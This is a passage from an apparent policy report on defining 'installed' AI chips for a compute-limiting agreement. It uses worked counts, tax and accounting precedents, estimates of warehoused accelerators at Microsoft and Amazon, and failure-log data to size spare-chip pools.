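The tests give the same result for idle chips, hot spares and loose chips in transit. They also give the same result for the switched-off server, unless someone cuts its power supply. Their results differ on the other four cases, and no two tests classify all four the same way.

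Whether a stand-alone server counts as installed will change as chips improve. Eight accelerators that are each 2.3 times as fast as an H100 add up to 18.4 H100-equivalents, enough to pass the network test even if the server isn't connected to any others. The draft by Scher and colleagues also counts any group with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory. Eight chips exceed that if each has more than 160 gigabytes, as several current models do.

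To see how far the totals could differ, suppose a company owns 11,320 chips:

- 7,200 in 100 running racks in a declared hall;
- 1,440 in 20 racks in a second declared hall, which is waiting for its grid connection;
- 2,160 in 30 complete racks in a warehouse;
- 200 in 50 spare trays on a shelf in the first hall;
- 320 in 40 office servers with eight H100s each.

The mounting test gives 11,320 installed chips, the network test 10,800, the hall test 8,840 and the power test 7,520. The highest count is about 1.5 times the lowest, although nobody has moved or hidden a chip.

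### The tax and accounting answer

Companies already have to decide when a machine counts as working equipment, because that is when they start spreading its cost over its useful life. The US Internal Revenue Service's *Publication 946 (2024), How To Depreciate Property* says an owner places property in service when it is "ready and available for a specific use", even if it isn't being used yet. In one of its examples, a machine arrives one year but isn't installed and operational until the next, so it enters service in the second year.

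Under this wording, Amazon's warehouse racks and the racks waiting for power would not count as installed, but idle chips, hot spares and the stand-alone server would. A server switched off for a day would also count, because the IRS treats a temporarily idle machine as still in service until its owner permanently withdraws it, for instance by selling it, abandoning it or moving it to a scrap account.

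An older tax-credit regulation, the IRS's *§ 1.46–3*, treats replacement parts as in service once an owner has set them aside for a particular machine to avoid lost operating time. Under that rule, a cold spare tray on a shelf would be in service while a complete rack in a warehouse would not, even though the rack could do far more computing. The regulation also treats working equipment as in service while it is still being tested. A similar rule would be useful in a chip agreement, because an operator could otherwise run a new cluster for months and call it testing.

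Other tax rules put spares in their own category. One, reproduced by Tax Notes, defines "rotable" spare parts as parts that an owner can remove, generally repairs, and then either reinstalls or stores for later. This describes the normal life of a replacement server fairly well, so negotiators who wanted a separate category for spares could start from this wording.

Financial accounts use a similar test. Alphabet, Google's parent company, defines assets not yet in service as those "not ready for their intended use", including servers still under construction or assembly. That wording doesn't quite settle whether a finished rack in a warehouse is in service. The rack needs no more assembly, but without power it can hardly be ready for its intended use.

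Alphabet had $78.6 billion of assets not yet in service at the end of 2025 and $122.8 billion by 30 June 2026, when its assets in service totaled $304.3 billion before depreciation (Alphabet, 2026). The amounts not yet in service include unfinished buildings, so they can't be used to count uninstalled chips. But they show that a very large owner already records the two categories separately.

The main benefit of borrowing this definition would be that owners have other reasons to report the date honestly. A company that wants an early tax deduction will say its servers are in service as soon as it can, but under a ceiling on installed chips it would want to say they were not. Giving the tax office one date and inspectors another would be awkward. An outside auditor also checks the owner's financial accounts.

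This protection is weaker than it sounds, partly because companies have a financial incentive to report a later date. Alphabet generally spreads the cost of a server over six years, so servers costing $3 billion add $500 million a year to expenses once they are ready. Reporting a later date makes profits look better, and it would also help a company stay under a ceiling. Auditors look for errors large enough to mislead investors, but an error of 0.1% in Alphabet's $304.3 billion would equal about 9,700 H100s at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give. A government's own clusters may have no public accounts.

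### The jet that wasn't in service

The word "use" can also mislead, because an asset can be used before it counts as in service. Journal of Accountancy's *Tax Court addresses "placed in service" date* (2014) describes the case of Michael Brown, a life insurance salesman who took delivery of a $22 million jet on 30 December 2003 and flew about 4,000 miles to business meetings that day. He also wanted a conference table and larger screens, which cost a little over $500,000 to add and were not in place until early 2004. The US Tax Court held that the jet had not entered service in 2003 and refused a deduction of more than $11 million.

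The court reasoned that an owner decides what function an asset has, and Brown had testified that he needed the changes. That reasoning favored the later date, so Brown lost because he wanted the earlier one. A company facing a ceiling on installed chips could use the same argument to delay the date its chips count as installed. It might announce that a cluster's function was to train a model on 50,000 chips. With 40,000 of them already running jobs, it could then say that none was installed because the cluster wasn't complete.

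A chip agreement could avoid this by specifying the function, for example "able to run any AI computation", instead of letting the owner choose it. Even then, the parties would probably need a standing body to settle doubtful cases. The Tax Adviser notes that the IRS and the courts have sometimes read the requirement narrowly and then reversed course, even though they were interpreting only one country's law.

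### Combining the tests

Requiring a chip to pass several tests would make the definition more precise, but an owner could keep a chip from counting as installed by failing just one of them. Requiring both a network above 16 and live power would give 7,200 installed chips in the example, fewer than either test alone. The office servers would not count because they are too small, and the warehouse racks would not count because they have no power. The running racks would also be excluded if the owner could cut their power before each count.

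If a chip instead had to pass only one of the tests, all 11,320 chips would count as installed, because all of them are mounted in something.

A default rule like the European treaty's for tanks avoids both extremes by making the owner prove that a chip is not installed. It could read: *a chip counts as installed unless it is in a declared store, without a power or network connection, and on a list of serial numbers.*

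| Rule | Installed | Not installed |
|---|---|---|
| Mounted | 11,320 | 0 |
| Live power | 7,520 | 3,800 |
| Network above 16 | 10,800 | 520 |
| Declared hall | 8,840 | 2,480 |
| Network above 16 and live power | 7,200 | 4,120 |
| Default rule, no declared store | 11,320 | 0 |
| Default rule, warehouse declared as a store | 9,160 | 2,160 |

Under the default rule, opening a breaker or unplugging a cable would no longer change the installed count. The company could lower that count only by moving chips to a place the other parties knew about. If it also moved the 200 chips in spare trays to the declared store, its installed total would fall to 8,960, but a technician would have to fetch each replacement from there.

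Chips in transit need a separate rule. A loose chip in a truck fails all four basic tests, so an owner could in theory keep some chips permanently in transit. Scher and colleagues address a similar concern by forbidding owners to rotate small sets of chips among sites to defeat monitoring. The simplest rule is that a chip keeps its old status until it arrives somewhere else. New chips would need a starting status, and a declared factory could count as their first storage site.

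The default rule also makes hiding chips riskier. If inspectors found 2,000 undeclared chips in a shed, the chips would immediately count as installed and might put the country over its ceiling. The inspectors would not have to show that anyone had run the chips or planned to.

This rule would burden honest owners, because the 1,440 chips in the unfinished hall would count as installed even though nobody could use them. The company could send the racks back to the warehouse, which would waste effort, or the parties could agree to treat an unpowered hall as temporary storage. That exception should end on the day the hall gets power, whether or not the owner has switched anything on.

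### Different limits, different definitions

A limit on training capacity should count the chips that could soon work together on one computation. The most suitable definition combines the network test with available power: *a chip counts when cables join it to more than the stated number of others, at a site with enough power to run them, even if that power is off.* In the example, this gives 7,200 chips, and 8,640 once the second hall gets its grid connection. Chips whose status is in doubt should count as installed. This definition excludes the office servers, which is acceptable if the aim is only to prevent large training runs. A limit on all use of AI would have to include them.

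If the agreement instead capped the number of chips a company could hold without installing them, the company would want as many as possible to count as installed. Under the mounting test, its reserve would count as zero even with 30 racks in a warehouse. Under the hall test, it could reduce its reserve by moving those racks into any declared building with floor space.

The power test suits this limit best, because an owner can satisfy it only by providing enough electricity to run the chips. It leaves 3,800 chips in the reserve, the most of any single test. The default should also be reversed, so that a chip counts as part of the reserve unless its owner shows it has a live power supply. If chips counted as installed unless shown otherwise, the company could empty its reserve on paper by declaring no stores. Whichever limit the parties choose, a chip whose status is in doubt should count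 in the category that the limit restricts.

An agreement with both limits would count some chips twice. Once the second hall had power, its 20 racks would count toward training capacity, and also toward the reserve while the breakers stayed open. The owner could end the double count by running the racks or returning them to the warehouse.

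## How many AI chips are stored uninstalled, and why?

The large cloud companies don't publish how many of their AI chips are uninstalled because there is nowhere to run them. The evidence comes from executives' remarks, leaked documents, and outsiders who compare chip sales with the electricity available to power the chips. It shows that some chips are uninstalled for this reason, but estimates of the number range from a few hundred thousand to several million.

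The concern goes back at least to April 2024, when Fortune's *The AI frenzy could fall flat as companies hoard chips* (2024) warned that buyers had too few data centers for the chips they were collecting. That October, Fortune's *Amazon's datacenter buildout is pushing limits* (2024) described an internal Amazon document that listed power, permits, water and labor as obstacles to new sites in the Americas.

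### Microsoft's chips without buildings

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in a podcast at the end of October 2025 that getting chips was no longer the company's problem. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft CEO says the company doesn't have enough electricity* quotes him as saying he had "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in" because he lacked "warm shells". A warm shell is an empty data center building that already has power and other services. Nadella didn't say how many chips Microsoft had in storage.

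In August 2026 The Guardian obtained internal documents that put Microsoft's installed accelerators at about 2.2 million by mid-year, according to eWeek's *Microsoft AI Power Bottleneck Raises Risks for Azure Growth*. The newspaper had expected roughly 4 million. According to ServerNews' *Баланс не сходится* (2026), it based that number on power capacity. Microsoft's AI data centers had about 1.2 gigawatts in 2024, and the company has since reported adding 5 more. The total of 6.2 gigawatts would provide about 1.6 kilowatts for each of 4 million chips. Microsoft called the estimates inaccurate but did not say what was wrong with them.

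The missing 1.8 million chips would suggest empty slots rather than stored chips, because the comparison starts from Microsoft's power and finds too few installed chips to use it. More likely, most of the new power runs ordinary servers. *Where're All The AI Chips?* (Zitron, 2026) cites a September Bloomberg report that only about 2 of Microsoft's 12 gigawatts were for AI chips. Spread over 2.2 million accelerators, 2 gigawatts is about 0.9 kilowatts each, which is plausible for a fleet of mostly H100s and H200s.

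The documents' figures for Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that includes the GB200 and GB300, are better evidence of storage. The Guardian expected Microsoft to have about a million of these chips, but the documents showed fewer than half that number installed. That leaves more than 500,000 chips unaccounted for, some of which may be in warehouses and others in data centers serving OpenAI that the documents might not cover.

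### Amazon's racks in warehouses

There is more evidence about Amazon, because Business Insider obtained the company's August 2026 emails about racks stored in warehouses for lack of power. The emails describe a new process, Early Rack Receipt, in which Amazon's cloud division, AWS, takes ownership of finished racks before they reach a data center. AWS expected about $5 billion worth of Nvidia GB300 racks in August and $3 billion worth a month "for the foreseeable future", according to *Amazon’s $5 billion Nvidia AI servers sit idle in warehouses* (Sunil, 2026). At least one team lacked "a clear forecasted path" for getting the racks into data centers.

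Amazon replied that storing finished racks this way was "best business practice", TechSpot reports. *Amazon lagert Nvidia-Racks zwischen, was bremst die Rechenzentren?* (SecurityDog, 2026) reports that Amazon's spokesperson said the company regularly keeps hardware near the sites that will use it, and denied that Amazon as a whole lacked a plan for installing the racks. The emails and the reply can both be accurate, since one team may not know where its racks will go even if the company does.

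*The AI Industry Is Lying To You*, an article in the technology writer Ed Zitron's newsletter Where's Your Ed At, prices a 72-chip GB200 rack at $3 million. At that price, the dollar figures would work out to about 120,000 chips for the August delivery and about 72,000 for each later month. GB300 racks are newer and may cost more, which would lower both numbers.

How many chips are in the warehouses at any moment depends on how long each rack stays:

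chips in storage = chips arriving per month × average months in storage

An average wait of one month would keep 72,000 chips in storage, and an average wait of three months would keep 216,000. If deliveries went to plan and Amazon installed none of these racks, it would have had $14 billion worth of them in storage by the end of November, containing about 336,000 chips. The actual number of stored chips is presumably well below that.

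Part of this stock may reflect a change in who owns the waiting racks. Amazon used to pay for equipment only after installing it, so suppliers financed whatever was on its way, according to 龙's article *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”，数十亿英伟达芯片堆在仓库积灰* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Amazon now bears the expense while racks wait. Under an agreement that counted chips by owner, the number of stored chips attributed to Amazon would rise even if no more racks were waiting than before.

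### Why chips wait

Leaving aside spares and repairs, chips end up in storage for several reasons, and some of them would disappear much sooner than others.

The reason given in Amazon's emails is a late grid connection, which can delay a site for years. Microsoft gave up its role as main customer of a planned supercomputer in Essex, England, after learning that the site might not have enough power until the early to mid-2030s, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Abandons UK AI Supercomputer As Grid Struggles to Keep Up* (2026). But a late connection leaves chips in storage only if someone has already bought them, and a customer who learns of the delay early enough can install them elsewhere.

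Other chips are stored until construction crews or parts arrive. Amazon is so short of plumbers and electricians in West Texas that it is paying to house workers for the two or three years a project takes, 龙 reports. In *AI data centers delays push inference chips into existing sites* (Anthony, 2026), Anton McGonnell of the chip company SambaNova says power and cooling equipment takes 18 to 24 months to arrive. He adds that new GPU racks can need 120 to 250 kilowatts each and a reinforced floor, so many older halls can't take them even if they have spare power. SambaNova sells air-cooled racks for those halls, which gives him a reason to stress the problem.

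Sometimes a building is ready before its equipment is. Where's Your Ed At's *Where Are All the Data Centers* (May 2026) reports that a third building at OpenAI and Oracle's campus in Abilene, Texas, was complete but had barely any hardware inside. A company with uninstalled chips can't put them in another company's empty building unless the two make a deal.

Amazon also chose to take delivery early because it feared that scarce racks would otherwise go to other buyers. That motive depends on a shortage, which may be easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a "sudden overhang of supply" in late November 2026. The chips in unsold servers are also stored, but they are waiting for a customer rather than for power.

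Some chips would be uninstalled even if every building were ready. Nvidia shipped about 3 million Blackwell GPUs in the four quarters before October 2025, or about 250,000 a month. Each month of average delay between leaving the factory and entering use therefore adds about 250,000 chips to the number in transit, in customs or waiting to be installed.

### Chips in China

A company that expects an export ban has a stronger reason to hoard chips than Amazon, which can buy newer ones next year. A company about to lose its supplier may want enough replacements to last several years. American officials worried about this when they drew up the export rules of January 2025.

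Heavy buying before a ban doesn't prove that the chips went into storage, because the buyer may install them immediately. A Chinese company that can get power and buildings more easily than chips has good reason to do so. Public evidence of large stores of uninstalled chips in China is much weaker than the evidence about Amazon.

Recent figures for China mostly concern smuggling. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* reported that analysts had traced more than 1.5 gigawatts of banned Nvidia chips to the country, perhaps as many as 1.5 million GPUs. The gigawatt figure measures the quantity of chips and doesn't show that they have been installed. Smuggling could also inflate estimates of how many chips are stored elsewhere. If a chip sold in another country ends up in a Chinese data center, an outsider who searches only known sites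 won't find it and may assume it is in a warehouse.

Chinese chipmakers' reports give a little more information. Epoch AI bases its estimates for Cambricon on an annual report that lists how many units the company produced and how many it sold. The difference is roughly how much unsold stock the company added that year, though it covers all of Cambricon's products and doesn't include chips its customers have stored.

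### Subtracting the chips that have power

Without a direct count, outsiders estimate the number of uninstalled chips by subtraction:

uninstalled chips = chips shipped − (power available for computing ÷ power per chip)

Suppose 3 million accelerators ship in a year, close to Nvidia's Blackwell figure, and new data centers provide 3 gigawatts to run them. A B200, one of the Blackwell chips, draws about 1.2 kilowatts, so 3 gigawatts can run about 2.5 million chips, leaving 500,000 uninstalled.

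But each chip also needs power for its share of the server's processors, fans and network switches. SemiAnalysis' *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma*, a 2024 article from a semiconductor research firm, treats 10 gigawatts as enough for 7.3 million H100s, or 1.37 kilowatts each, although the H100 itself draws only 0.7 kilowatts. A 72-chip rack at 120 kilowatts, the low end of McGonnell's range, needs 1.67 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the same 3 gigawatts would run only 1.8 million chips, and the number left over would more than double.

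The 3 gigawatts may also include cooling. Zitron's newsletter assumes that a data center needs 1.35 watts in total for every watt that reaches the computers. On that assumption, only 2.2 gigawatts would be available for computing, and 1.67 million chips would be left over.

Two other corrections reduce the number. If delivery and installation normally take three months, 750,000 of the year's chips are still being delivered or installed. Operators also free up power when they retire old chips. Unplugging 300,000 H100s would free about 410 megawatts, enough for almost 250,000 of the new accelerators.

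| Assumption | Chips with power | Chips left over |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 kW per chip | 2.50 million | 0.50 million |
| 1.37 kW per chip | 2.19 million | 0.81 million |
| 1.67 kW per chip | 1.80 million | 1.20 million |
| 1.67 kW, and the 3 gigawatts includes cooling | 1.33 million | 1.67 million |
| 1.67 kW, with three months' deliveries on their way | 1.80 million | 0.45 million |
| The same, after operators retire 300,000 H100s | 2.05 million | 0.20 million |

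The highest result is more than eight times the lowest, although shipments and new power are the same in every row. Shipments are also uncertain, because Epoch AI derives them mainly from chip companies' revenue and reported prices. *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* gives a range for each total. If the true figure were 10% below 3 million, the last row would have no stored chips instead of 200,000.

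The method works better for one company with good records than for the whole world. An inspector who knew the company's deliveries, retirements and metered power could correct for most of these errors, but an outsider has to guess at all of them.

### Zitron's estimate

Zitron, a persistent critic of the AI boom, makes the boldest claim about stored chips. In a September 2026 article, he argues that most of the GPUs Nvidia has sold are in inventory, and that the company's growth comes almost entirely from customers who buy chips speculatively and take years to install them.

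The clearest number is in Zitron's May article, where he concluded that 2 million Nvidia Blackwell GPUs were in warehouses. Nvidia had shipped 3 million, and he believed that no more than a million were running. The shipment figure comes from Nvidia's chief executive. Zitron based his estimate of running GPUs on company announcements, local news and Microsoft's construction updates, in which he found few large data center projects from 2023 or 2024 that had fully opened.

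Zitron's search found real delays, and some companies did call a site operational when only one of its buildings was. But the search has a serious weakness as a way to count running chips, because it counts any capacity he could not find as nonexistent. The analyst Ben Bajarin objected that Microsoft had built much of its capacity without publicity. Zitron answered that so many data centers would have left some trace.

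SemiAnalysis found a similar problem in another low estimate, from the research company Sightline Climate, of about 5 gigawatts under construction in the United States. SemiAnalysis' *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter* used satellite images and found more than that at the two largest cloud companies alone. This doesn't directly refute Zitron, because data centers under construction aren't running yet, but it shows how much a list of announced projects can miss. SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* also describes unprecedented growth in the capacity Microsoft built for itself in 2024 and 2025, in addition to the billions of dollars' worth it rented from CoreWeave and Oracle.

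Zitron's May article also miscalculates how many chips a given amount of power can run. It equates 2.96 gigawatts of computing power with about 284,600 H100s, or 10.4 kilowatts per chip, which is closer to what a whole eight-chip server draws. At the 1.37 kilowatts per chip that SemiAnalysis' figures imply, the same power would run about 2.2 million H100s. An error of this size makes a data center seem able to hold far fewer chips than it can, and so makes more chips seem uninstalled.

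Zitron's estimates of new capacity have also changed. In March he estimated that about 3 gigawatts of computing power came online during 2025, but in May he doubted that more than that had come online in two years. By the arithmetic in the table, the March figure would be enough for 1.8 to 2.5 million Blackwells if nothing else used the power. He also thinks that companies have refitted older halls for Blackwell chips, which a search for new buildings would miss.

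Zitron also suspects that Nvidia is pushing more AI chips onto its customers than they can use, and TechRadar's *The gaming GPU shortage might be happening for a reason* connects this theory to the shortage of gaming cards. The Amazon emails don't fit the theory well, because they describe a buyer that took racks early for fear of losing them. Still, Zitron is probably right that the number of stored chips isn't negligible, since Nadella and the Amazon emails both support this.

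### What company accounts can show

Chips that Microsoft or Amazon buys for its own data centers, including any in storage, appear in its accounts under property and equipment, not under "inventory," which covers goods for sale. Some companies report separately the property and equipment that is not yet in service.

Alphabet is one of them, but its figure also covers unfinished buildings and servers still being assembled, so it doesn't show how many chips are stored uninstalled. At $3 million per rack, every $10 billion of finished Nvidia racks in the figure would mean 240,000 chips. The accounts don't show how much of the total is racks, and Alphabet also uses its own TPUs, which cost a different amount.

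A rise in depreciation is a more indirect sign that new equipment has started work, because companies start spreading a server's cost only when it enters service. Zitron used this method in May. If equipment is depreciated over six years, or 24 quarters, each extra dollar of quarterly depreciation represents $24 of new equipment.

The method undercuts Zitron's own conclusion when applied to Microsoft. In the quarter he examined, Microsoft's depreciation rose from $9.198 billion to $10.167 billion, which implies about $23 billion of newly working equipment. At his price of $50,000 per B200, that could be as many as 465,000 chips drawing about 560 megawatts. He could find no more than 500 megawatts of new Microsoft capacity for the whole year.

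The result is only a rough estimate. Some of the $23 billion must be ordinary servers and buildings, so the number of chips could be much lower. The rise in depreciation is also a net figure. Old equipment drops out once it is fully written off, which hides some of the new equipment. Amazon's depreciation fell that quarter, for example, although the company almost certainly installed some new equipment.

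A company can take chips off its books while keeping them in its data centers. According to the Wallstreetcn article, the Financial Times reported in October 2026 that Amazon wanted to sell about $8 billion of Nvidia chips to a company funded by outside investors and rent them back. Amazon would own no part of that company. At $3 million a rack, the sale would cover about 190,000 chips, so anyone estimating Amazon's holdings from its accounts would need to know about the deal.

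### How many, and for how long

The evidence supports a range of about 250,000 to 2 million uninstalled chips worldwide in 2026. The lower figure is one month of Blackwell deliveries at the 2025 rate, which would be uninstalled even if nothing went wrong. The upper figure is Zitron's estimate. The range equals about 1% to 10% of the 20.2 million leading AI chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's total.

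The true number is probably in the lower half of that range. Amazon's early deliveries account for at most 336,000 chips. Microsoft's unexplained Blackwells add more than 500,000, but only if all of them are in storage, and some are probably in use at data centers missing from the documents. Other companies must have chips in storage too, and a large hidden store in China or elsewhere could push the total higher.

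A rack probably stays in storage for months rather than years, because leaving it idle is expensive. In mid-October 2026 a B200 rented for $6.01 an hour, up about 40% from its low in January, according to an index that Wallstreetcn cites. At that rate, a rack of 72 chips would earn about $316,000 a month before costs, so for each idle month the owner forgoes revenue equal to roughly a tenth of what the rack cost. Stored chips also lose value as newer chips come out. Wccftech's *Microsoft CEO Doesn't Want Buy Over One Generation of NVIDIA AI GPUs* reports that Nadella has said he doesn't want to buy too many chips of one generation.

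The practice of keeping chips in storage looks likely to last longer. In its emails, Amazon projected new racks every month with no end date, and it expects demand to exceed its capacity in 2027 as well. If the late-November overhang lasts, buyers will have less reason to take racks early, but falling rents will also make idle racks cheaper to keep. An inspector who visited Amazon's warehouses twice, six months apart, would probably find different racks in storage each time.

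## How many spare and broken chips does a large cluster need?

Even an operator with plenty of power keeps some chips out of use, because chips break and need replacing. On plausible assumptions, a cluster of 100,000 chips needs about 800 extra chips to cover repairs if technicians replace chips singly, and about 6,400 if they replace whole boards of eight. Both numbers depend on how often technicians have to remove a chip, but the published logs mostly record how often training jobs stopped.

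### Meta's 2024 log

The best-known record comes from Meta, which trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, chips that are now two generations old. A single failed chip can stop the whole training job. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days of the training, during which the job stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of the stops, for instance to upgrade firmware, and the other 419 were unexpected.

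Meta blamed 148 of the unexpected stops on faulty GPUs and 72 on the high-bandwidth memory attached to them. (Its table prints 30.1% beside the 148, which would fit 126 stops better, but the counts add up to 419 only with 148.) If each of those 220 stops had involved a different chip that had to come out, the yearly removal rate would have been:

220 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 9%

Meta also lists 48 stops under four smaller GPU categories, such as on-chip memory and temperature sensors. Including them would raise the rate to 11%. The log doesn't record what technicians did next. Some chips may have stopped the job more than once, and others may have needed only a restart, so 9% is probably too high an estimate of removals.

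### Stops, resets and removals

A stopped job may only need a restart from its last saved state. If a chip is stuck, the operator can reset it or reboot its server without removing the chip. The operator uses a stored spare only to replace a chip that has been removed.

Errors can far outnumber chip removals. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 855 days of records from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Its 848 A100 and A40 chips logged 63,253 errors, but more than 38,000 of those were memory errors that came almost entirely from one chip. Resets or reboots could clear most of the serious errors. The researchers found severe memory faults on at most ten chips, which they think staff probably replaced. That would mean removing about 0.5% of chips a year or less, though this leaves out chips replaced for other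 reasons, and Delta's chips were busy only about half the time.

A newer, smaller record shows the same thing. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 55 days on a South Korean cluster of 504 B200s. Ten of the cluster's 17 failures produced a fault code from the chip. The recommended response was to restart the program in two cases, reset the chip in six, and reboot the server in two. Counting all ten as removals would give a rate of 13% a year, while counting only recommended removals would give zero. The actual rate was somewhere in between, because the operators did replace some hardware. The repaired machines then could not rejoin the cluster because nobody had renewed the software licenses, and a training job waited for hours.

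Meta's interruption rate seems to have fallen since Llama 3. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on a recurring job with about 32,000 GPUs. The Llama 3 log gives a rate of 3.8, assuming eight chips per server. Faulty GPUs and their memory caused 205 of the newer job's 678 interruptions, which on the same assumption is equivalent to about 3% of chips a year. The Meta team attributes the lower rate to earlier fixes and a policy of quickly isolating malfunctioning chips.

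Again, some of these interruptions came from the same few machines. The team traced 37 cases of corrupted numbers to seven servers, sometimes after days of investigation. Someone who counted each case as a separate failed server would have ordered 30 replacements too many.

The 3% yearly rate may not hold for larger clusters. At the rate of interruptions Meta saw on 32,000 GPUs, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every 50 minutes, but Salpekar and colleagues say one occurs every 18 minutes at that size. If GPU faults caused the same share of these interruptions, the yearly rate would be back at about 9%.

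| Record | Chips | What the count includes | Implied yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 16,384 H100s | Stops blamed on GPUs or their memory | 9% |
| Salpekar and colleagues | About 32,000 GPUs | The same two causes | 3% |
| Lablup | 504 B200s | Failures with a GPU fault code | 13% |
| Cui and colleagues | 848 A100s and A40s | Chips with severe memory faults | 0.5% or less |

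*ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures, cites a much higher failure rate from IBM's experience, with 2% to 5% of hardware failing each month, or 24% to 60% a year. Many of these failures needed a repair by the vendor. The figure seems to cover hardware in general, so a good part of it may be drives, network cards and power supplies.

### Spares in the rack

When a chip failed on Meta's largest clusters, the simplest recovery system released every GPU and requested a complete new set, which could take up to five minutes. Keeping a few GPUs ready as hot spares removes most of that delay.

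*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) explains how the Chinese company decides how many standby machines to keep. Its engineers estimate the chance that any one machine fails on a given day and use that to calculate how many could fail at once. They keep enough standby machines to cover 99% of cases and replace those they use. The standby machines stay in a low-power mode with their software already loaded.

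| Cluster | Machines or chips in use | Hot spares | Spares as a share of those in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, small job | 128 machines | 2 machines | 1.6% |
| ByteDance, large job | 1,024 machines | 4 machines | 0.4% |
| Lablup's B200 cluster | 60 machines | 3 machines | 5% |
| LLM360 K2 | 60 machines | 4 machines | 6.7% |
| Nvidia's advice for a 72-chip rack | 64 chips | 8 chips | 12.5% |

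The K2 figure comes from *LLM360 K2* (2025), a report on training an open model. The team had hardware trouble almost every week. Small clusters keep proportionally more spares than big ones because random failures average out less across fewer chips. New hardware also raises the share of spares needed. *SIGMA* (2025) reports that users of one platform with an early accelerator reserved backup capacity in case failures suddenly spiked.

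A machine that an operator pulls out of a job may still work. ByteDance's software once removed six machines because it could not identify which of them was causing a job to hang. After several days of stress tests, engineers found that two were defective. On the Korean cluster, three of the 63 machines accounted for more than half of the times a machine was left out of a large job. Operators often avoided these three on suspicion, because one slow machine delays all the others. They ran small jobs on them instead, which also tied up the spares.

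The recommended allowance for spare and broken chips is larger for rack-sized machines. Nvidia recommends running 64 of the 72 chips in an NVL72 and keeping the other eight as spares or on low-priority work, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Data Centers Need High Reliability Semiconductors*. CoreWeave likewise tells customers to plan for two of a rack's 18 trays, or eight chips, being out at any time. If more than two trays are out, CoreWeave takes the whole rack out of service.

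On that advice, an operator who wanted 100,000 chips at work would install 112,500. Cui and colleagues reach a similar range by simulation, projecting that large jobs would need 5% to 20% extra capacity. The Delta GPU servers they studied were available 99.5% of the time, but staff needed up to 48 hours to let running jobs finish and then reboot, so most of the extra capacity covers servers waiting for a reset.

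Such figures are a reason to set the installed ceiling a little higher, because hot spares would count as installed under all four of the draft definitions compared earlier. They don't justify a very large pool of stored spares, although an operator might cite them for that.

### Working out the pool

Cold spares replace chips that technicians have removed. How many an operator needs depends on how many chips are away for repair at once, and the calculation is the same as for Amazon's stored racks:

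average number in repair = N × r × t

Here N is the number of chips installed, r is the share that technicians remove each year, and t is the repair time in years. For 100,000 chips, a removal rate of 9% and a repair time of 30 days:

100,000 × 0.09 × 30/365 ≈ 740

Both inputs are illustrative: the 9% is the Llama 3 figure, and the 30 days is an assumption.

An operator with exactly 740 extra chips would run short about half the time, because failures don't arrive evenly. If they are independent of one another, the number in repair follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of unrelated events. With an average of m, the chance of finding exactly k chips in repair is:

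P(k) = e<sup>−m</sup> × m<sup>k</sup> ÷ k!

The standard deviation of this distribution is the square root of m, or about 27 chips here. To have enough on 99% of days, the operator needs roughly 2.33 standard deviations above the average:

740 + 2.33 × 27 ≈ 800

That is 0.8% of the cluster. On an average day, about 740 chips are in repair, which leaves only about 60 of the 800 as working spares. An inspector who kept finding 800 working spares would have good reason to think the operator had overstated the failure rate or the repair time.

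A small cluster needs a larger margin relative to its size. With 1,000 chips and the same rates, an average of seven are in repair, but the operator needs 14 spares, or 1.4% of the total, to cover 99% of cases. A hundred such operators with separate pools would need 1,400 spares, while one operator with the same total number of chips would need 800. An allowance of 0.8% for every company would therefore be too low for the small ones.

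It is usually fair to assume that failures are independent. ByteDance's engineers found it extremely rare for several machines to fail at once, though they also prepare for a catastrophe, with a probability under 1%, that takes out 32. But a shared defect can cause many failures together. On Meta's 32,000-GPU job, a firmware bug disabled a growing number of storage drives, and a similar flaw in a batch of chips could use up the spares in days. No reasonable margin for chance failures would cover that, so an agreement would need an emergency procedure.

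### One fault, eight chips

The calculation so far assumes that technicians can remove one chip and leave its neighbors in place, which is possible on some machines but not others. Lenovo's *Remove an H100/H200 GPU and heat sink module* describes how two people with a lifting device can take a single GPU out of an eight-GPU server. For an older server with A100s, Dell tells technicians not to remove any GPUs from the board, because the replacement board comes with eight new ones attached.

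In Nvidia's GB200 racks, the tray is the natural unit for counting spare and broken chips. Slides from Hot Chips (2025), a chip designers' conference, show that Meta's version has two GPUs per tray instead of Nvidia's four and spreads the same 72 chips over two racks. A fault that disables one tray therefore affects twice as many chips in Nvidia's layout as in Meta's.

| Chips removed per fault | Average number out | Extra chips for 99% cover | Share of the cluster |
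|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 740 | 800 | 0.8% |
| 2 | 1,480 | 1,600 | 1.6% |
| 4 | 2,960 | 3,200 | 3.2% |
| 8 | 5,900 | 6,400 | 6.4% |

Every row has the same number of faults. In the bottom row, about 5,200 of the 5,900 chips out for repair still work and are there only because they share a board with a broken chip. A category for "chips in repair" could therefore contain mostly working chips, and the other parties would be unwise to treat it as harmless.

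The parties could ask operators to remove working chips from faulty boards where the design allows it. Lenovo already has technicians take the GPUs off an H100 board before returning it, so a faulty board can be sent back without its eight chips.

Some faults occur outside the chips. Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, reported that the copper backplane connecting the chips in a GB200 rack was still unreliable after extensive testing, and that operators lacked good tools to find the errors. A bad backplane stops the rack from working, but the rack's 72 chips stay in place and don't need replacing, so spare chips don't help.

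### How long is a repair?

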